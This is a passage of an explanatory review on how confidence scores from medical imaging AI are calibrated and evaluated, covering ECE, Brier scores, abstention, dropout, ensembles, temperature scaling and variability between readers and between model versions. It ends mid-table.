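# Uncertainty in AI diagnosis from medical images and pathology slides: what studies of calibration and variability have found

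## What an AI reader's confidence score means and how it is checked

Most AI programs that read medical images are classifiers. They sort an X-ray, a mammogram, a CT or MRI scan, or a digital picture of a tissue slide into one of a few categories, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, and attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to the answer. A doctor who sees 0.95 beside a diagnosis will tend to read it as a 95% chance that the diagnosis is right. The true chance is sometimes close to that and sometimes far from it. Checking this requires comparing a large set of scores with the diagnoses that the patients turned out to have.

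### From image to score, and from score to answer

*Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*, a 2022 review by Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, describes the convolutional neural network as the usual classifier for scans. Each layer slides small grids of numbers (weights) across the image and records how strongly each spot matches the pattern in the grid. Successive layers shrink the image and pick out features at larger scales. During training, the network processes images with known diagnoses, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error.

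The network's last layer produces a raw number for each category, called a logit, which can take any value. A formula called softmax turns the logits into scores that add up to 1 by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign" become scores of 0.88 and 0.12. The confidence score is the highest of these, here 0.88. When an image can show several findings at once, as a chest X-ray can, a similar formula called the sigmoid gives each finding its own score between 0 and 1.

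Tissue slides need an extra step because a digitised slide can contain billions of pixels. Software cuts the slide into thousands of small square tiles, and a network turns each tile into a list of features. A pooling step then merges these lists into one description of the slide, which the classifier uses to compute its score. Pooling can use a plain average, a maximum, or a weighted average with weights learned in training. A tumour that fills three tiles out of five thousand barely affects a score based on a plain average, while a score based on a maximum can depend on one tile with a fold or a smear of ink.

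The system flags a finding only if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. The threshold need not be 0.5. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tuned a separate threshold for each chest finding. They measured confidence as the distance between a case's logit and the threshold, since cases close to the threshold are the most likely to be misclassified.

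### Why a high score need not be a probability

Softmax makes the scores add up to 1, as probabilities do, but doesn't guarantee that they match real-world frequencies. Doubling the logits in the example above, to 4 and 0, raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98 without changing the answer.

Training tends to make networks overconfident. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gave to the correct category. A correct answer scored at 0.90 adds 0.105 to the loss and one scored at 0.99 adds 0.010, so the loss keeps falling as scores rise, even when every training answer is already correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) examined this effect in networks that classify everyday photographs. A small five-layer network of an old design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate,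 but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Late in the large network's training, its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on those images got worse, so it became more accurate but its probabilities became less believable. Networks that were deeper, wider or trained with weaker penalties on large weights were more overconfident, though the paper did not claim to have shown the cause.

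This surprised people at the time because work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-category tasks. It also may not hold for all networks. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites later work in which a network's design affected calibration more than its size did, and in which recent models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Overconfidence therefore has to be measured on each system.

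### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Most studies of medical AI report *diagnostic AUROC* first. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of diseased cases caught against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Diagnostic AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change it. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) add in *Individual predictions matter* that it is an average over a whole test set and can stay steady while individual patients' scores change a good deal.

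*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and observed frequency. Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If an AI reader is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.80 should be right. Calibration describes groups of cases, because a single answer is either right or wrong. When there are more than two categories, calibration can also be defined more strictly. Lane distinguishes calibration of the top answer alone, of each category's score, and of the whole list of scores at once. A skin classifier could be well calibrated on its leading diagnosis while the 5% it assigns to melanoma is unreliable, and a doctor deciding on a biopsy may care most about that 5%.

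*Confidence AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures how well confidence scores separate the system's correct answers from its mistakes. A value of 0.5 is again no better than chance.

A classifier can be good at ranking patients by disease but mediocre at separating its correct flags from its false ones. At the hospital that supplied the training images, the convolutional chest X-ray classifier of Chapagai and colleagues had a diagnostic AUROC of 0.847, averaged over 14 findings, yet only 36% of its flags were correct. Most findings are absent from most films, so false flags easily outnumber correct ones even when only a modest share of healthy films score above the threshold. When confidence was used to tell the correct flags from the false ones, the AUROC was 0.646.

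### Measuring calibration

Researchers commonly show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort cases into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. With perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The plain diagram does not show how many cases each group holds, so a large dip may come from only a few patients.

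Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of cases in group g, N is the total number of cases, and the sum runs over all groups. In an example with 200 cases, the system gives a confidence of 0.95 on 100 of them and is right on 80. It gives 0.60 on the other 100 and is right on 60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Each group holds half the cases, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

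The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the confidence on case i, and y_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. (Many studies put the disease score and the presence of disease in their place.) Lower is better for both measures.

Neither number is enough alone. The table gives four sets of scores for the same 200 cases. The same 140 answers are right in each set, so the accuracy is always 70%. The ECE uses ten groups of equal width.

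| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Confidence AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 100 cases (80 right), 0.60 on 100 cases (60 right) | 0.075 | 0.62 | 0.211 |
| 0.80 on the first 100 cases, 0.60 on the other 100 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |
| 0.70 on every case | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 0.52 on every right answer, 0.51 on every wrong one | 0.183 | 1.00 | 0.239 |

A constant score of 0.70 can be perfectly calibrated, but it gives a doctor no reason to check one patient rather than another. Lane lists this among the weaknesses of ECE, since anyone who knows how often a system is right can get a perfect value without looking at an image. The scores of 0.52 and 0.51 have the opposite fault. They make the system look unsure about every case, but a cut-off between them would catch every error. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation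 Practices for Failure Detection* that calibration and the ranking of errors are independent requirements.

The Brier score combines calibration with how well the scores separate surer from less sure cases. It equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for that separation, plus a term that depends only on how often the answers are right. For the overconfident but informative scores in the top row, that is 0.01125 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.21125. The constant score gets a slightly better 0.21, with no penalty and no credit, even though it doesn't distinguish between cases at all.

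Recalibration, the step from the top row to the one below it, changes the scores but not the answers. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a very simple form of recalibration, worked well on most of their datasets. It divides all logits by a single number, chosen on a separate set of cases with known answers. With two categories and a threshold of 0.5, this doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence, so it can repair calibration but cannot help find errors.

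ECE also depends on how the test cases are grouped and how many there are, not just on the system. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 cases at a confidence of 0.62, and on 50 of 100 cases at 0.68. If all 200 are in one group, from 0.6 to 0.7, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is zero. If the group is split at 0.65, the ECE is 0.18. Wide groups hide errors that cancel out, and narrow ones hold so few cases that chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. According to Lane, the measured ECE of a system with fixed calibration falls as the number of test cases grows, so values from a study of 300 patients and one of 30,000 are not comparable. ECE can also be small when a system badly underestimates the risk of a rare disease. If a system gives a disease score of 0.001 to patients of whom 1 in 100 is ill, the score is too low by a factor of ten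 but adds only 0.009 to the ECE.

Researchers have proposed many fixes, such as groups with equal numbers of cases, and Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics. Grouping is still used, for example in *CalCErt* (2026), a method for medical image classifiers. *CalCErt* starts from the gap in each confidence group, then computes a limit on how much that gap can change when someone alters the images slightly.

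### Answering fewer cases

A system can use its confidence score for abstention, which means withholding its answer on uncertain cases and passing them to a doctor. The answered share is the fraction of cases it still answers. If right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, accuracy on the answered cases rises as the answered share falls. In the top row of the table, accuracy is 70% when the system answers every case and 80% when it answers only the 100 cases with a confidence of 0.95. The constant score is the same for every case, so it can't help the system choose which to answer, and accuracy stays at about 70% whichever half it answers.

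The gains from filtering by confidence are often modest. In the chest X-ray study, 56.6% of the convolutional classifier's flags at two hospitals in Hanoi were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%.

An AI reader can abstain from uncertain cases without calibrated confidence scores, as Jaeger and colleagues argue. A hospital can use past cases to choose a cut-off, such as one that keeps errors to at most 5% of the answers given, and apply it to new cases without treating the score as a probability. This error limit holds only while new cases resemble the past ones. Calibration matters when a person reads the score or combines it with other evidence.

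Confidence AUROC can mislead when used to compare systems, because a worse classifier may score higher if many of its mistakes are obvious and so easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues therefore favour the error rate among answered cases, averaged over every possible share of cases answered. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that this measure is also biased, since a system that starts out more accurate scores better even if it is no better at spotting its errors. Reporting accuracy and confidence AUROC side by side is therefore sensible.

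Performance also does not always improve when a model answers a smaller share of cases. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, combined chest X-rays with intensive-care records to predict 25 conditions. Their main model had an average diagnostic AUROC of 0.739 on all patients, but only 0.705 when averaged over the range of shares answered. For many conditions, the AUROC levelled off or fell as patients with uncertain predictions were excluded. Part of the fall probably occurs because the AUROC becomes erratic when few patients with a rare condition remain among the answered cases. The researchers note such collapses at the extremes of the range.

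Lechuga López and colleagues favor miscalibration on patients who have the condition as the explanation. The model's overall ECE was about 2 on a scale of 100, while their version for those patients alone was 49. However, the formula for the second figure appears to group patients by their true diagnosis. If 100 patients each have a disease score of 0.10 and 10 of them are ill, the score is perfectly calibrated, but the disease rate among those 10 is 100%, which leaves a gap of 0.90. Even a well-calibrated model would therefore produce a large value for a rare and hard-to-detect condition, so the 49 is weak evidence of overconfidence. Their retraining experiment, which put extra weight on rare conditions, is more informative. The model's overall ECE rose from 2.1 to 4.9, but its AUROC, averaged over different shares of cases answered, also rose, from 0.705 to 0.764. The gains were uneven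 and seldom statistically significant for individual conditions, but they fit the argument that better calibration and more useful abstention don't always go together.

### Uncertainty in the case and uncertainty in the model

A score near 0.5 can have two causes. The image may be ambiguous because the film is blurred, the biopsy has too little tissue, or the cells look halfway between benign and malignant. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) gives low contrast and varying dose in X-rays, and reconstruction artefacts in MRI, as examples of problems in the image itself. Alternatively, the image may be clear enough to an expert, but the model was trained on too few similar examples, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

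Uncertainty can come from an ambiguous case or from a gap in the model's training, and the remedies differ. An ambiguous case calls for another test, perhaps a repeat scan or a special stain. A gap in training calls for a human reader now and more training images later. In principle, more training data reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the model.

Uncertainty from an ambiguous case is hard to separate in practice from uncertainty due to the model's limited training, because the division depends on what information the system receives. A shadow that nobody could classify from one chest X-ray may be clear on a CT scan, so adding the scan can remove uncertainty that looked irreducible. But the scan also gives the model more to learn, so the model's own uncertainty may grow if the number of patients stays the same. Moreover, any estimate of how ambiguous a case is comes from a model,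 and a poorly trained model will estimate it poorly.

A plain softmax score comes from one set of weights, so it does not account for other weights that would have fitted the training images equally well. Lambert and colleagues class it as a measure of ambiguity in the case only. An image of a kind absent from the training data can still score 0.99. Dropout and ensembles are attempts to capture the uncertainty about the weights by comparing several outputs for the same image.

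### The reference diagnosis is uncertain too

Every measure so far counts answers as right or wrong, which assumes the right answer is known. In some cases, later surgery or follow-up establishes it. Very often, though, the reference is a person's reading of the same image, and people disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings.

Zech and colleagues cite a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues' readings of abdominal and pelvic CT scans 30% of the time, and with their own earlier readings 25% of the time. Readings of prostate scans seem to be more consistent. In the PET/CT study *Interreader and Intrareader Reproducibility of 18F-Flotufolastat Image Interpretation*, each reader matched their own earlier verdict in at least 86% of patients when they read the scans again at least four weeks later.

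Pathologists vary in the same way, and how much depends on the question. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports how consistently pathologists on a training course scored PD-L1, a protein whose level in a tumour helps doctors choose treatment. They scored the same samples on two days, giving 4,441 pairs of readings. With a cut-off of 1% of tumour cells, 4.1% of their verdicts changed between the two days, compared with 8.6% at a cut-off of 50%. These pathologists had just been trained in this task. Changes were generally more common over six months on ordinary breast biopsies. According to earlier figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, and 53% of benign samples with atypical cells.

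Agreement is thus lowest for borderline cases, where a second opinion from a machine would be most welcome. Skin lesions show the same pattern. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* cites 50% agreement among pathologists on whether a lesion was a severely abnormal mole or a very thin melanoma, and much better agreement on clearly benign and clearly malignant lesions. Diagnostic standards also change over time. In another study, pathologists re-read lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnosis, and they diagnosed melanoma in about a third of those originally called moles.

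For prostate cancer, the review *Low‐risk prostate lesions* reports agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between pairs of 23 specialists ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, and an AI system in the same comparison scored 0.62. In a separate study, pathologists and trainees graded 22.5% of cases lower than an expert consensus did and 7.0% higher. Because most of these errors were in the same direction, averaging many readers would not remove them.

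Summary figures can also hide disagreement about the cases that matter most. In English breast screening, two readers independently judge each mammogram. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers more than 400,000 women and finds lower percentage agreement for women who had cancer than for those who did not. Most women screened are healthy, and nearly all readers pass their mammograms, so these easy cases dominate the overall figure. Kappa was higher for women who had cancer, because it depends on how common each verdict is.

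Errors in the reference diagnosis limit what a calibration study can show. Suppose that a system is truly right on 95% of the two-category cases where its confidence is 0.95, and that the reference diagnosis is wrong on 10% of them, independently of the system. The two agree in 86% of cases, either because both are right (0.95 × 0.90) or because both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10). The study would report overconfidence of 9 percentage points in a perfectly calibrated score. If the system learned from the same readers who supply the reference, and picked up their habits, the error is in the opposite direction and the score looks better than it is. Panels of several readers reduce the noise, but their majority vote still records a three-to-two split as a plain yes. For this reason, some work on conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible diagnoses, keeps the individual votes.

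## The first uncertainty estimates, from 2016, and how they compare with a plain score

A plain softmax score does not show whether a slightly different network, or a slightly different picture of the same patient, would have led to another answer. Within about three years, researchers proposed four remedies, all still in use. Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and test-time augmentation each produce several scores for one image and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Temperature scaling keeps the single score and corrects its size.

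### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the software switches off a random share of the network's units, the small computing elements that make up each layer. This keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one unit, which makes it less likely to memorise the training images. After training, all the units are normally switched back on.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), presented at a conference in 2016, proposed leaving dropout on after training. An image goes through the network T times, each time with a different random set of units switched off. The average of the T scores becomes the system's score, and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty. Suppose five passes give one X-ray disease scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and give another X-ray 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. Both average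 0.70, but the standard deviations are 0.16 and 0.016.

The justification comes from Bayesian statistics, which uses every set of weights that could plausibly explain the training images instead of one best set. An exact calculation takes too much computation for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout before every layer approximates a Bayesian model called the deep Gaussian process. Each random pass then acts roughly like a draw from the plausible sets of weights. On an image unlike anything in the training data, those sets may give widely different scores, and the spread of scores should indicate how uncertain the network is.

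A network that already has dropout layers needs no retraining, but each image needs T passes instead of one, which multiplies the total computation by T. Gal and Ghahramani describe the running time as unchanged because the passes can run in parallel.

### Ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) doubted the Bayesian account of dropout. The range of plausible weights has to depend on the data, but engineers often don't use the data to choose what share of units dropout switches off. They found it more natural to see dropout as an average over many networks that share weights, and proposed averaging fully separate networks instead.

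Their method trains five networks of the same design on the whole training set, each with different random starting weights and a different image order, and averages their scores. They also tried the older practice of giving each network its own random resample of the training images. This made results worse, probably because each network then sees only about 63% of the distinct images.

The benefit of averaging has an exact size. For a patient whose outcome y is 1 (diseased) or 0 (healthy),

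(average score − y)² = average of (each score − y)² − variance of the scores

Suppose two networks score a diseased patient at 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Averaging the scores instead gives 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The reduction of 0.04 is the variance of the two scores. Because variance is never negative, an ensemble's Brier score is never worse than the average Brier score of its members. The more their scores differ, the larger the improvement, and identical scores give none.

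On a large collection of everyday photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the gain came by the fifth network. In another experiment, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. Dropout classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The ensemble's uncertainty about letters rose much faster than dropout's as the ensemble grew.

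Five networks take five times the training, storage and computation of one. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines structures pixel by pixel, a five-network ensemble took about four times as long to run as a dropout model. That ratio depends on how many passes the dropout model makes, since a hundred passes need more computation than running five networks of the same size.

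### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation makes several copies of an image, rotates, rescales or flips them, and runs each copy through the same unchanged network. If the scores differ widely, the answer depends on details that should not matter. According to *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2018), developers had already used such copies to raise accuracy, and Ayhan and Berens showed in 2018 that the spread of the scores was a useful measure of uncertainty for photographs of the retina.

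The method needs no retraining but requires one pass through the model per copy. Someone has to choose changes that don't alter the diagnosis. A left-right flip is harmless on a tile of tissue, but a flipped chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side.

Dropout and test-time augmentation measure different things, so a case can look certain by one and doubtful by the other. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* cites a 2020 comparison on brain tumour scans in which variation between predictions tracked errors in the outline more closely when it came from altered copies of the scan (test-time augmentation) than when it came from dropout. Dropout also tended to mark large regions as somewhat uncertain, which gives a reader little help in finding the error.

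### Temperature scaling

In temperature scaling, the single number that divides every logit is the temperature, T:

confidence = max softmax(z / T)

Here z is the list of logits. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With two categories, for example, a confidence of 0.95 means odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, about 4.36 to 1, which is a confidence of 4.36 / 5.36 = 0.81. It also lowers 0.80 to 0.67 and 0.60 to 0.55.

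The three cases are still in the same order, so the better calibration does not help a doctor find the errors.

With three or more categories, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of images ranked by confidence. Suppose one image has scores of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, their top scores become 0.46 and 0.51, so the first image now ranks below the second.

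Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest loss on the calibration cases, which takes a fraction of a second. For their 110-layer network, which sorts photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with thousands of adjustable numbers, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it fitted chance patterns in the small calibration set. All these corrections depend on new cases resembling the ones used to fit them.

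| Method | Extra training | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already has dropout layers | One pass per sample; 10 to 100 in the medical studies below |
| Ensemble of five | Four more networks | Five passes |
| Test-time augmentation | None | One pass per altered copy |
| Temperature scaling | One number, fitted in under a second | One pass |

### Dropout on photographs of the retina

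An early large medical test was on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) tested whether a network could pick out the photographs it should pass to a doctor. They used 35,126 photographs from a public competition for training and validation, and tested on another 53,576 from the competition and 1,200 from Messidor, a separate French collection. One network was trained to detect mild or worse disease, and another to detect moderate or worse disease. Each photograph went through 100 dropout passes, which together took less than 200 milliseconds.

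On the competition photographs, the network for mild disease was right about 87% of the time. When the researchers set aside the 20% of photographs with the widest spread, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. The network made about 13 errors per 100 photographs, and about 5 of those errors were among the 20 photographs set aside for doctors. The network was right about the other 15, so doctors would have spent most of their extra work confirming correct answers.

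Diagnostic AUROC rose as well. For mild disease it went from 0.889 with no photographs set aside to 0.898, 0.908 and 0.918 with 10%, 20% and 30% set aside. For moderate disease it rose from 0.927 to 0.956 over the same range, and the gains on Messidor were similar. The British screening standard of the time required a program to catch 85% of diseased eyes and clear 80% of healthy ones. Some settings met it only after uncertain cases were set aside, which is easier than meeting it on every patient.

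For mild disease, setting aside up to about 30% of photographs by their plain softmax score worked worse than choosing them at random. Leibig and colleagues attributed this to miscalibration, but simple overconfidence cannot be the reason, because correcting it would not change the order of the cases. The scores may have leaned towards one category, so that the doubtful photographs did not score near 0.5. The plain score did work as a measure of uncertainty for a third network, which another programmer had built for the competition.

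The spread reflected some real ambiguity. At one cut-off, nearly 20% of the photographs set aside came from patients with one eye labelled healthy and the other diseased, compared with about 8% of those kept. However, the spread did not reliably distinguish the competition's retinal photographs from 49,101 everyday photographs, because the uncertainty values for the two sets overlapped too much. A second model, which learned what the network's internal features normally look like, separated them much better. Researchers have since used dropout to set aside uncertain lung slides and to make scores more consistent across repeat images.

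### Predicting whether doctors will disagree

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) instead tried to identify the retinal photographs on which doctors would disagree, since those patients stand to gain most from a second opinion. Each photograph had been graded on a five-step scale, usually by one to three doctors. For more than 20% of the photographs, the grades fell on both sides of the threshold for referral to a specialist.

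One approach is to train a classifier to predict the share of doctors who would choose each grade, then compute the disagreement from those shares:

disagreement = 1 − Σ p_k²

where p_k is the share choosing grade k. This is the chance that two grades drawn at random from those shares differ. The other approach is to train a model on the disagreement itself. Raghu and colleagues proved that the route through the classifier is biased when doctors know something that the image does not show, such as the patient's history. Suppose a photograph fits two kinds of patient equally well. Doctors who know the history all call one kind diseased and the other healthy, so they never disagree. The classifier can only learn shares of 0.5 and 0.5, from which the formula gives a disagreement of 0.5. A model trained on the disagreement learns the correct value, 0.

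Direct prediction had a small but consistent advantage. It gave a photograph with high disagreement a higher uncertainty score than one with low disagreement 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the better classifier. Hidden information may not fully explain the advantage, because direct prediction also did better on artificially blurred pictures of digits and objects, where nobody had hidden information.

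The researchers also used a smaller set of photographs, most with more than ten individual grades, for which three doctors had agreed on a final grade through discussion. They ranked these photographs by how far the individual grades differed from the agreed one. The direct models reproduced this ranking about as well as a new sample of five doctors' grades would, and the classifiers did about as well as a sample of four would.

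Direct prediction is expensive because it needs training images that several doctors have graded. It is also narrower than a confidence score, because it predicts only whether doctors will disagree about a photograph. The model's diagnosis can be right or wrong in either case.

### How the methods fared against the plain score

Mélanie Bernhardt and two colleagues at Imperial College London ran a broader test in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, using six medical image datasets: tiles of colon tissue, microscope images of kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. On each, they compared the plain softmax score with eight alternatives, including dropout with ten passes and ensembles of three networks. Others measured how close an image's features were to those of training images, or used a second network that learned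 to predict the first one's confidence. They trained every network with dropout so that the benefits of better training would not be mistaken for a better uncertainty estimate.

No alternative beat the plain score consistently. The team repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs and got the same result. Every score did better than chance, with a confidence AUROC above 0.75 on all six datasets. But on most datasets, a cut-off that accepted 80% of the correct answers also accepted a large share of the errors.

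Jaeger and colleagues argued that earlier studies had made new methods look better than they were. Separate research communities had each tested their own methods with their own measures, mostly on images very similar to the training set. Some had tested whether a score could detect unusual images, which is a different task from detecting wrong answers. Confidence AUROC could also mislead. ConfidNet, the second-network method in the Imperial College test, had beaten dropout on that measure in its inventors' experiments on everyday photographs, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed the result. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and it had a lower error rate among answered cases when averaged over all possible shares of cases answered.

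They then compared more than a dozen scores on six collections of images, including one of lymph-node tissue with and without cancer. The plain score, or its average over 50 dropout passes, was best or close to best almost everywhere, except on images from categories absent from training. Dropout did not help consistently on the lymph-node images. For a convolutional network, it cut the averaged error rate from 1.0% to 0.7% on familiar tissue but raised it from 14.3% to 15.1% on tissue unlike the training data. For a vision transformer, a newer design without convolutions, it raised the rate on unfamiliar tissue from 6% to 30%.

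The study also tested whether different formulas, applied to the same dropout passes, can separate doubt due to an ambiguous image from doubt due to limited training. This separation is part of dropout's theoretical appeal. A formula meant for ambiguous images did better on familiar images, but the formula meant for limited training did not do better on unfamiliar ones.

Rounding can also make a plain score look worse than it is, because a network's highest scores may all become exactly 1 and lose their order. On the lymph-node images, the transformer's confidence AUROC was 0.96 with ordinary 32-bit numbers but 0.89 when the researchers stored the logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space.

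*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) extended the test to four medical tasks. The table gives the same averaged error rate, in per cent. The changed images come from a hospital collection or laboratory batch that was not used in training. For the lung nodule task, they instead show a type of nodule that was left out of training.

| Task | Familiar images: plain score | Familiar images: dropout average | Changed images: plain score | Changed images: dropout average |
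|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 22.1 |
| Skin lesions | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 12.6 | 32.4 | 31.8 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.5 |

The dropout average was the best method overall, but its gains were small. On the skin lesions, its results matched the plain score's to three digits, which suggests that switching off units barely changed that network's output. When the skin images showed lesion types held out of training, the averaged error rate was 49% with either score. On chest X-rays, dropout helped when the researchers brightened the images and hurt when they darkened them. Bungert and colleagues concluded that no method they tested was reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

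### The case for ensembles, and comparisons since 2025

Supporters of ensembles can argue that these results are weak evidence against their method. Neither Jaeger and colleagues nor Bungert and colleagues included ensembles. The Imperial College team did, but it used three networks instead of five and tested them only on familiar images, while much of the original case for ensembles concerned unfamiliar ones.

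The choice of measure also matters. The Imperial College ensembles were more accurate than single networks on every dataset. On the abdominal CT slices, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.1%, which removes about a fifth of the errors before anyone sets aside a case. Confidence AUROC does not reflect this improvement, which would matter to a hospital concerned with how many wrong answers get through.

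*Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) cites a 2020 argument by Fort and colleagues that ensembles do better than dropout because the outputs of separately trained networks are less correlated than those of dropout passes. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration methods in general, cites 2019 work that attributed dropout's poor calibration to too little variety among its passes. Both points fit the variance formula, in which averaging helps only to the extent that the scores differ.

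Recent medical comparisons have not settled the matter. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.073 for an ensemble that detects 14 findings on chest X-rays, against 0.759 for dropout. The dropout model must have had a fault of its own, since a system that gave every finding a score of 0.5 could not have an ECE above 0.5, and the paper treats the dropout trial as a failure. The ensemble's 0.073 is not impressive either, because giving each finding one fixed score across all X-rays could produce a lower ECE.

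The evidence on medical images so far supports averaging several outputs more strongly than using any special measure of their spread. Averaging tends to make the answers somewhat more accurate, and the plain confidence score of the averaged output has usually been about as useful for finding errors as more elaborate formulas.

Dropout is still useful when a hospital lacks the resources to run several networks. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a system that sorts MRI scans by type of brain tumour and withholds an answer when the averaged dropout scores are spread too evenly across the types. When it answered for 95% of scans, its accuracy was about 98%. A method that needs less computation, in which the network outputs a confidence estimate in a single pass, failed on the same task.

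In the same study, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the plain scores from about 0.07 to between 0.016 and 0.020. The fitted temperature was below 1, which means the networks had been underconfident, probably because they were trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct category slightly below 1. Lowering their scores on the assumption that neural networks are always overconfident would have made the calibration worse.

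## Different answers from equally good models and repeat images, studied since 2019

Separately trained networks often score the same image differently, but a hospital that installs one network sees only one of these scores. Since 2019, researchers have trained the same system many times, or compared several images of the same patient, to measure how much a person's result depends on chance.

### Fifty versions of one chest X-ray model

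Zech and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet, a 2017 network for detecting 14 findings on chest X-rays. They trained it 50 times on the same 78,468 X-rays, with the same settings and starting weights, changing only the order of the images. Order matters because the algorithm adjusts the weights after each small batch of images, and each adjustment affects the ones that follow.

Each version then scored 22,433 new X-rays. The researchers converted every score to a percentile rank, its position among all the scores for that finding. One patient's rank for pneumonia ranged from 48.2 to 95.3, so one version placed the patient near the middle and another in the top 5%. Across all X-rays and findings, an X-ray's highest and lowest ranks for a finding were 43.0 points apart on average. The highest score for an X-ray was typically about 12 times the lowest.

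These figures compare the extremes of 50 versions, so they overstate how much ranks would change if a hospital replaced one version with another. If an X-ray's ranks followed a bell curve, two versions picked at random would differ by about a quarter of the full range, or 11 points. A large change in rank can also reflect a small change in predicted risk. The average pneumonia score was 0.012, and the scores different versions gave the same X-ray had a typical standard deviation of 0.004. Differences that small could reorder a queue of X-rays waiting for a radiologist, but they would hardly matter to a doctor who reads the score as a probability.

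Diagnostic AUROC gave little sign of any of this. For pneumonia it averaged 0.760, and 48 of the 50 versions lay within a band 0.023 wide. For fluid around the lungs the band was 0.004 wide. A small example shows how AUROC can stay the same while patients' scores change:

| Patient | Score from version 1 | Score from version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B, diseased | 0.4 | 0.9 |
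| C, healthy | 0.6 | 0.1 |
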